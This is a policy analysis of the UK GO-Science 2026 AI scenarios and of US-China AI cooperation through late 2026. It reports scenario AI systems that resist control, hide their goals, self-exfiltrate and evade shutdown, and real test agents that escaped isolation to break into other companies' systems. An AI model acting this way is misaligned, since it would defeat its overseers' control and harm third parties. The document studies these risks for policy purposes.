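In the tables behind its 2023 scenarios, GO-Science recorded which outcomes experts found coherent with each other. The 2026 tables have the same layout, but most entries describe one thing causing another. The table below collects the entries that involve cooperation, which GO-Science spreads over several tables and doesn't combine.

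| Cause | Effect | How firmly stated | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable AI | Less cooperation | Already happening in one entry, possible in another | Arms race |
| More capable AI | More cooperation | Possible | None |
| Wider access to models | Less cooperation | Without qualification | Open-source developers can compete closer to the frontier |
| Less secure AI | More cooperation | Possible | None |
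| More cooperation | More secure AI | Necessary for global standards | AI development is global |
| Less cooperation | Less secure AI | Likely | Confused or opposing standards, and a race |
| Less cooperation | Dangerous capabilities sooner | Possible | A race |
| More cooperation | Wider adoption | Expected | Less large-scale misuse, more public trust |

Only two of these links would raise cooperation, and they are the only two given without a reason. Both are new since 2023. The earlier tables paired safety problems only with low cooperation, because experts had noticed that both existed and thought they might be related.

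GO-Science's reason for linking access to cooperation doesn't explain the link. If open-source developers need less computing power and data, they can catch up with the leading companies, but that doesn't mean governments will cooperate less. GO-Science gives a better reason elsewhere in the annex, where it argues that the spread of open-source models reduces central control and undermines governance standards.

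Some of the labels are also unreliable, so the explanations are a better guide to what causes what. In its 2023 scenarios, GO-Science listed "Less safe" as an outcome that goes with low capability, and explained that misuse could grow even if AI stayed fairly weak. In 2026 it kept almost the same explanation but changed the label to "Higher security".

### The incident loop and the race loop

The links form two loops. In the incident loop, harm from AI leads to cooperation, which then reduces the harm.

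1. AI systems malfunction, or criminals and hostile states misuse them, with serious results.
2. Governments see that they can't protect their citizens alone, because developers in other countries also build AI.
3. They agree on shared safety standards.
4. Developers follow the standards, so AI becomes more secure and incidents become rarer.

Preventing incidents weakens the motive that started this loop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 serious incidents would happen each year without cooperation. Each safety measure that governments enforce together prevents one incident a year. Governments enforce one measure for every two incidents in the previous year. After a year with 12 incidents, they enforce six measures, and incidents fall to six. The next year they enforce only three, and incidents rise to nine. The number eventually settles at eight a year.

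Real-world agreements often outlast the alarm that led to them, because they set up inspections and reporting duties that continue in years without incidents. But governments may enforce them less strictly when they are under less pressure. The partial compliance in Augmented Growth slightly resembles this weaker enforcement, although GO-Science doesn't suggest that governments in that scenario have forgotten the incidents.

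In the race loop, capability leads to rivalry, and rivalry leads to neglected safety.

1. AI becomes capable enough to offer a large military or economic advantage.
2. Rival governments compete for it and let their safety standards drift apart.
3. Developers neglect security to save time.
4. Dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, which makes the race more intense.

Each government's attempt to get ahead gives its rivals a reason to speed up. GO-Science notes that some methods of monitoring and controlling AI slow systems down and make companies that use these methods less competitive. A reckless developer can gain an edge by skipping them, and careful rivals must then do the same or risk falling behind.

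In Augmented Growth, AI systems do much of the AI research, but with diminishing returns because computing power and good data are scarce. In Take-Off, AI systems also automate research, but this leads to rapid self-improvement. The difference between the two scenarios may therefore depend as much on limits on the technology as on how governments respond to incidents.

The loops are connected. A race makes AI less secure, which should cause incidents, and those incidents could prompt cooperation that ends the race. But the cooperation might come too late, because governments usually take years to negotiate common standards. In the Take-Off scenario, AI overtakes human experts in 2029 and controls critical systems by 2030.

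Cooperation could also make later incidents worse. According to GO-Science, cooperation builds public trust, which increases adoption, and people are likely to give secure systems more autonomy and less supervision. A failure would then do more damage. GO-Science makes a similar point about Transformation Economy, where the rapid spread of AI into payment systems and other critical infrastructure increases the potential impact of a cyberattack. The incident loop might therefore produce fewer but more serious incidents, though this is an inference from several separate entries.

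### Incidents in the five narratives

| Scenario | What goes wrong | What governments agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented Growth | Malfunctions and malicious use, without details | Safety standards among allies, international baselines |
| Open Frontier | Rogue AI systems, service outages, frequent cyberattacks | Nothing described |
| Transformation Economy | Serious malicious use | Nothing described |
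| Take-Off | Signs that the leading system is resisting control | Rival AI alliances |
| Slow Burn | Minor accidents, election interference, cyberattacks that rarely escalate | Nothing described |

Augmented Growth is the only scenario in which the incident loop clearly works, and even there cooperation may not have caused the safety improvements. GO-Science says that dangerous incidents led to both international cooperation and progress on technical safety. Developers can now partly verify how their systems reason, and users find it harder to get around the safeguards. Companies could have made these improvements after a bad incident without any international agreement. In Transformation Economy, they make much the same progress through technical research, while cooperation is at its lowest.

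An agreement might help most by spreading these methods to developers who would otherwise ignore them, though enforcing them worldwide is still a problem in both scenarios. GO-Science says the shared standards in Augmented Growth generally ensure technical safety, but it doesn't show how much safer they make AI than the companies' own work would.

Serious incidents don't reliably lead to agreement in the scenarios. Open Frontier scores only 2 for cooperation, even though operators there occasionally lose control of AI systems because of sabotage, failures that spread between systems, or misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its operators didn't intend. Some of these rogue systems have gathered resources, coordinated vast numbers of copies and avoided shutdown. These incidents sound at least as alarming as anything in Augmented Growth.

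Comparing Open Frontier with Slow Burn suggests that poor security can damage relations between governments. Strong defences keep state cyberattacks from escalating in Slow Burn, whereas attackers generally have the advantage in Open Frontier and their attacks worsen international tensions. In Augmented Growth, poor security instead improves relations, and the annex covers only this helpful effect. If the harmful effect is also real, poor security and low cooperation can reinforce each other even when AI is improving slowly.

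In Take-Off, the leading AI system has developed its own goals during training, including resisting human control. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. People don't act on the warning, partly because the system hides its goals well. Other incidents look isolated or spurious, fixes appear to work, and nobody can verify the system's reasoning. People also dismiss safety concerns because of the arms race, so the race loop stops the incident loop from starting.

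### Visibility, blame, leadership and openness

The narratives differ in at least four ways that could explain why incidents lead to cooperation in one scenario but not in others. GO-Science is most explicit about visibility, saying that the system's deception in Take-Off leads people to dismiss their concerns. It also finds, as a general point, that more capable systems will be harder to evaluate. If so, governments may get fewer clear warnings just when the race is speeding up, although GO-Science doesn't draw this conclusion. Visibility can't explain the outcome in Open Frontier, where the outages and attacks are obvious.

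Whether governments blame one another might explain the difference. The 2023 narratives suggested that harm helps cooperation when governments don't hold one another responsible, and in Open Frontier states carry out many of the attacks. But this explanation is an inference, because neither the 2023 nor the 2026 scenarios state it. GO-Science doesn't say who caused the incidents in Augmented Growth. It mentions uncertainty about who is behind an attack only in Take-Off, as something that could lead to a dangerous miscalculation.

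The rogue systems in Open Frontier also count against this explanation. No government is directing them, so rivals could have treated them as a shared problem. Perhaps the rivals can't tell an escaped system from one that a hostile state released on purpose. If so, a joint team of investigators might do more for cooperation than another declaration.

GO-Science only partly explains how leadership in AI affects cooperation. It says that Western rules in Open Frontier have little effect on the leading Chinese systems. In Augmented Growth several American companies lead, and the United States belongs to the Five Eyes, so standards agreed among allies reach the most important developers. This may have made the agreement possible, but that is an inference. American leadership clearly isn't enough by itself, because American companies also lead in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, where cooperation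 is at its lowest. A country that is far enough ahead may see little reason to accept shared rules.

GO-Science states that openness reduces cooperation, but the scenarios fit this only partly. Open Frontier has the most open models and little cooperation, while Transformation Economy has the most closed models and even less cooperation. Cooperation is highest in Augmented Growth, where access is in the middle of the scale. Controlled access may help cooperation by making rules easier to enforce, unless one country has so much control that it doesn't need to agree on any. That would fit all five scenarios, but so would other explanations, because the scenarios differ in too many other ways.

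### What the annex offers as evidence

The annex divides its evidence on global cooperation into cooperation, conflict and supply chains. Most of this evidence describes the present, and very little is about what makes governments agree.

GO-Science lists three positive signs for cooperation: the OECD's AI principles, the Global Partnership on AI and, most recently, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. The list omits the commitments companies made at Seoul, the network of AI safety institutes and the new UN panel, which all existed when the report came out. Against these positive signs, GO-Science says that competition and security worries have led more countries to assert control over their AI infrastructure, talent and rules. It cites the US Federal Reserve Board for the claim that only American or Chinese laboratories have the means to reach artificial general intelligence in the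 next five years.

Much of the rest describes each power's strategy. China exports cheaper open-source models and builds influence through the BRICS+ group of emerging economies and its Digital Silk Road, a programme of digital infrastructure abroad. The United States signs bilateral technology deals with allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, while the EU tries to depend less on foreign technology. The United States has far more computing power than China, but GO-Science expects China's energy supply to give it an advantage in the longer term. GO-Science's source for this is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which wants more power stations and data centres in the United States.

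GO-Science does identify a cause in its evidence on conflict, where it says high tensions make cooperation more difficult. It adds that AI speeds up military decisions and that an AI weapon might upset the military balance. On supply chains, it again stresses the world's dependence on Taiwan, noting that TSMC alone has over 70% of the global market. This makes the supply of chips vulnerable and export controls powerful. But dependence on the same factories could give rivals a reason to protect them together or to fight over them, and GO-Science doesn't discuss which is more likely.

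Nearly all the factors in this evidence hinder cooperation. GO-Science cites no source for its claim that incidents mobilise cooperation. Its security section describes two real cases from 2025, a largely automated Chinese espionage campaign and a scheme in which North Korean operatives used AI to get jobs at large American companies. GO-Science uses them to show that malicious use is serious, but doesn't consider whether either brought governments closer together. The 2023 report at least discussed the institutions that countries built after the Second World War and the effect of the invasion of Ukraine on Western alliances. The 2026 evidence omits both examples, although the new claim about incidents needs historical support more than anything in the 2023 set did.

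### How large an incident, and of what kind?

GO-Science never says what size or kind of incident would turn rivalry into agreement, which is the most serious problem with its account. It calls the incidents in Augmented Growth "dangerous" and says they happened in the real world, but not when they happened, how many people they harmed or which countries they affected. Almost any outcome would therefore fit the scenarios. If governments cooperate after a disaster, the world looks like Augmented Growth, and if they don't, it looks like Open Frontier or Take-Off.

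GO-Science asks officials to work out how they would know which future is approaching and what they should monitor. They could count incidents, but a high count is consistent with both Augmented Growth and Open Frontier. The 2023 narratives were more helpful because each had a section on turning points in 2025, which the 2026 narratives lack. GO-Science focused on outcomes in 2030 because AI was changing so quickly that detailed predictions about particular models could soon be out of date. That is a good reason not to forecast models, but a much weaker reason to leave out the political events that lead to an agreement.

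A scenario writer could have used history to narrow the possibilities and describe a believable incident. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, they had set up a hotline and agreed a partial ban on nuclear tests. Each side blamed the other for the missile crisis, so blame doesn't always prevent agreement. In both cases the danger was obvious to everyone and the first agreements were narrow. Two examples can't establish a rule, however, and AI developers are harder to monitor than nuclear tests.

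GO-Science describes the scenarios as "plausible and stretching" and intends them for testing assumptions and policies. Its first report defined a plausible scenario as one that its experts generally felt could happen, which is a much lower standard than proving what would cause it. Someone testing whether a policy would survive in a world of allied standards and patchy compliance needs a clear description of that world, and the incident that produced it hardly matters. A precise threshold, such as a number of deaths or a cost in pounds, would also be false precision, since nobody knows where it lies.

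This is a good defence of the scenarios as a stress test, but GO-Science also recommends using them to ask whether a shock would make one future more likely than another, and for backcasting, which means working back from a preferred future. Both uses depend on what causes each future. An official who works back from the agreement in Augmented Growth will find that it followed a series of dangerous incidents, which no government would plan to bring about. The official would have to find another route to the agreement, or prepare for an incident by agreeing with other governments in advance how to report and investigate it.

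## International cooperation since June 2026

GO-Science published its new scenarios on 15 June 2026. Less than four weeks later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. By late September, the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. Events happen in the same order in the Augmented Growth scenario, where malfunctions and misuse bring governments together. But the United States and China were also negotiating over tariffs, and the heads of leading laboratories were publicly asking for a slower pace of development, so the order of events doesn't show whether the break-in led to the agreement.

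### The intrusions

OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. It had meant to isolate the agents while they took a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. By 25 September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and had also disclosed that agents had probed US government websites.

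These incidents are a fairly good test of the idea that harm makes governments more likely to cooperate when they can't blame one another for it. Companies caused them by accident while AI was advancing quickly. The companies also disclosed what had happened, whereas in Take-Off the leading system hides its behaviour and people dismiss the warnings. The test is limited because a few break-ins are much less frightening than a disaster. If governments had done nothing, that wouldn't have shown that incidents never bring them together.

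The clearest response was domestic. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. It is voluntary, and it doesn't count as international cooperation because no other government is a party to it. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to announce controls to ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is almost exactly what happened in the July intrusions. This is good evidence that the incidents changed what American officials asked of American companies, but the evidence about what they asked of China is weaker.

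### A dialogue and a warning channel

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024.

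The U.S. and Chinese governments announced the results at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both sides' wording, which is nearly identical.

| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
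| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American text doesn't limit the dialogue to systems that far exceed human abilities.

The wording doesn't define an incident or oblige either government to report one. It isn't clear, for example, whether Washington would have to tell Beijing if an American laboratory lost control of an agent that never left American networks. Governments also have a reason to keep quiet, because a warning can reveal how capable their systems are and how badly they guard them. A channel like this probably helps most when an incident has already crossed a border and the other side might mistake it for an attack.

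Bessent gave more detail in a speech shortly before his November trip to China. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a change, because China has mostly stayed out of practical work on testing since Bletchley. But more than six weeks after the two governments announced the warning channel, he still described it as something they were establishing.

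### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent had said the two sides would advance the dialogue there, so the summit may have been the exchange they had promised for November. Accounts of the summit describe what the presidents said about AI, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session on testing or incidents.

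The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". Two months earlier, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) had contrasted the talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026) notes that nobody has explained what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

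Bessent announced a more specific result the same day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would apply to a drone choosing a target, while the second might apply only to the decision to launch an operation.

The Chinese government hasn't publicly confirmed either version. The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and named no limits on military systems. The understanding also leaves open whether a commander could approve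 a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike, a question raised in the Czech article.

The understanding that Biden and Xi reached in November 2024 covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but it was clear which decision had to stay with humans. The new one between Trump and Xi covers far more and is much vaguer. The vagueness matters because the US and Chinese armed forces both want to use more AI. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 30 September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Even if a human were involved in everything the command does, that person might have only seconds to object.

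### Chip controls and the race

Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Renting had let companies get around export controls by training models on chips they couldn't import. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

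Nvidia's H200 is still the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own supply, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Trump said after the summit that he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none, but that China would then make them itself. Neither Bessent nor Trump suggested loosening the controls in return for Chinese help on safety.

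Trump also hasn't agreed to slow AI down. VOA reported that at the APEC summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. These statements can be reconciled, since his government has consistently rejected rules from international bodies, while a deal he negotiates with Xi leaves him free to decide what is in it.

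Bessent argued that the military understanding has nothing to do with competition. He is probably right, because, like the nuclear understanding of 2024, it doesn't require either country to give up any lead. A guardrail that limited how fast companies could train new models would be much harder to agree on. Trump has told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", and if he believes that, he has little reason to accept such a limit.

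### What caused the September agreement?

| Possible cause | Evidence for a link | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | The channel is for AI incidents, and the intrusions came two months earlier | The governments' announcements on AI don't mention the intrusions |
| Trade talks | Trade negotiators held the first session, during a round of trade talks | They could have talked about trade alone |
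| Pressure from laboratories | Weeks of public appeals came first | The laboratories mainly asked for a slower pace, which the agreement doesn't cover |

Trade talks have the best-documented link to the AI dialogue. The September round also dealt with tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment, so the dialogue was one item in a larger package, and Xi's visit gave officials a deadline for finishing it. This explains how the two sides came to meet and why they made the announcement when they did, but not why they put AI on the agenda.

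The content of the agreement suggests a link to the incidents. The governments could have started with jobs, research or standards, but they chose a way to warn each other when something goes wrong. Lim and Kok also treat the proposal as a sign that both sides saw AI risks as urgent. However, rivals often set up a hotline first, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis, so an official might have proposed one without knowing about the attack on Hugging Face.

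Pressure from the laboratories has the weakest link to the negotiations. It included an AI employees' letter of 28 July and a 12 September essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which called for the industry to pace its progress and for global cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed. The essay came only eight days before Bessent and He held their first session on AI, which left very little time to change the agenda of a negotiation between governments. Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, after that session. The appeals may still have made it easier for Trump to announce an agreement at home, where he had been telling voters that AI needed no restraint.

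The most likely explanation is that the trade talks gave the two governments a place to meet and a deadline, while the incidents influenced what they discussed. If so, GO-Science is partly right, but incidents may do more for cooperation when rivals are already negotiating about something else, a condition that Augmented Growth doesn't mention. Evidence that officials had drafted the warning channel before July would weaken even this version of the claim.

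GO-Science also credits incidents with leading to shared safety standards. By early December, the United States and China had agreed to talk, warn each other and write some guardrails, but they had not published a standard that developers could follow. In the incident loop, they have recognised a common problem but not yet agreed on a solution.

Incidents have also given American officials an argument for racing China. In the CNBC interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. The first claim is wrong, since the July intrusions involved American models. But his argument shows how a government can use harm it attributes to a rival as a reason to race, even though Bessent also cited accidents as a reason to talk to China.

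Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council think tank, told VOA that fatal mistakes involving military AI would keep happening until a catastrophic one forced everyone to reconsider. He would prefer governments to work out in advance how an AI error could start or prolong a war. This preference is closer to the Canadian scenarios, where agreement has to come before the disaster, than to GO-Science's.

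Trump's November promise of guardrails is no better evidence for GO-Science. It followed a series of technology outages in the United States, after which he replaced the White House's cyber director. KJZZ mentions the outages as a political difficulty for him but doesn't say that AI caused them. His party had also just lost ground in the midterm elections, where voters from both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres. Any of these could have made guardrails more attractive to him.

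### December 2026 on the cooperation scale

GO-Science doesn't score the present on its own scale, so the scores below are this report's judgement. There are separate scores for conflict, supply chains and agreement on AI, with 5 being the most stable or cooperative.

| Component | Range | Best guess | Main reason for a lower score | Main reason for a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on AI | 2 to 3 | 2 | No shared standards, and guardrails without a text | The two leading powers have a dialogue and have agreed on a warning channel |
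| Conflict | 2 to 4 | 3 | Wars in Ukraine and Iran, and AI in cyberattacks | American and Chinese leaders and armed forces are talking |
| Supply chains | 2 to 4 | 3 | Tighter limits on chips and rented computing power | The trade truce has held |

Agreement on AI has the narrowest range of scores. A 1 would be too low given the September dialogue and the safety institutes' earlier work, and a 4 would require at least one written rule that both powers accept. If the guardrails become a written text with a way to check compliance, the score should rise quickly.

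The range for conflict is wide because GO-Science's definition is unclear. The bottom of its scale describes conflict caused by AI rivalry, but its evidence chapter covers all violence. Counting every war gives a low score. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* notes that China's account of the Shenzhen meeting didn't mention Iran or Ukraine directly. Counting only conflict over AI gives a higher score, since the United States and China are competing without fighting.

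Recent contacts between the United States and China help a little. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also reaffirmed that a nuclear war "must never be fought", as quoted in Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). But the three leaders agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks, and Xi warned Trump again about Taiwan at the Shenzhen meeting.

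The answer for supply chains depends on the buyer. A Chinese laboratory that can't import the best chips and is losing the option of renting them would choose a 2. A British company that buys computing power from American suppliers might choose a 4. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to maintain a trade truce that was due to expire in January. They are also planning tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, but UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* describes these as non-sensitive goods, which presumably excludes advanced chips. The cuts are good for trade but provide little evidence about AI.

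The three best guesses average 2.7, which rounds to 3. The low ends of the ranges average 2, and the high ends average 3.7, which rounds to 4. A single score could therefore place December 2026 level with Open Frontier, level with Slow Burn, or above every scenario except Augmented Growth, and readers would not see which values had been averaged.

The single score also hides changes that offset each other. Between June and December, agreement on AI improved while access to chips got worse. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI, and Washington restricted a route around its chip controls. If agreement and access each moved by one point, the average would be the same in both months, and an official who tracked only the average would miss both changes.

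### The closest scenario

On cooperation, the present looks most like Slow Burn. The scenario's trade controls, human involvement in military AI and contained cyberattacks are all recognisable in late 2026, but the scenario includes nothing like the warning channel or the dialogue. It also assumes that AI progress slows after 2028, which nobody can check yet.

Parts of other scenarios fit too. Trump's belief that the winner of the race wins everything matches Take-Off, where states fear that even a small disadvantage could be permanent. He has also said that he won't allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforced that, countries that rely on American computing power would have less control over it, as in Transformation Economy. This would affect Britain even if relations between the US and China kept improving.

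None of the scenarios has the combination of countries that are now cooperating. In Augmented Growth, the strongest agreement is among allies. In 2026, the new cooperation was between the two main rivals, the United States and China, which set up a dialogue without Britain or the EU while one of them tightened chip controls on the other. A British plan based on Augmented Growth would assume that Britain helps to write the rules. But the guardrails that Trump and Xi have promised could affect British companies through the American models they use, even though no British official helped to negotiate them.
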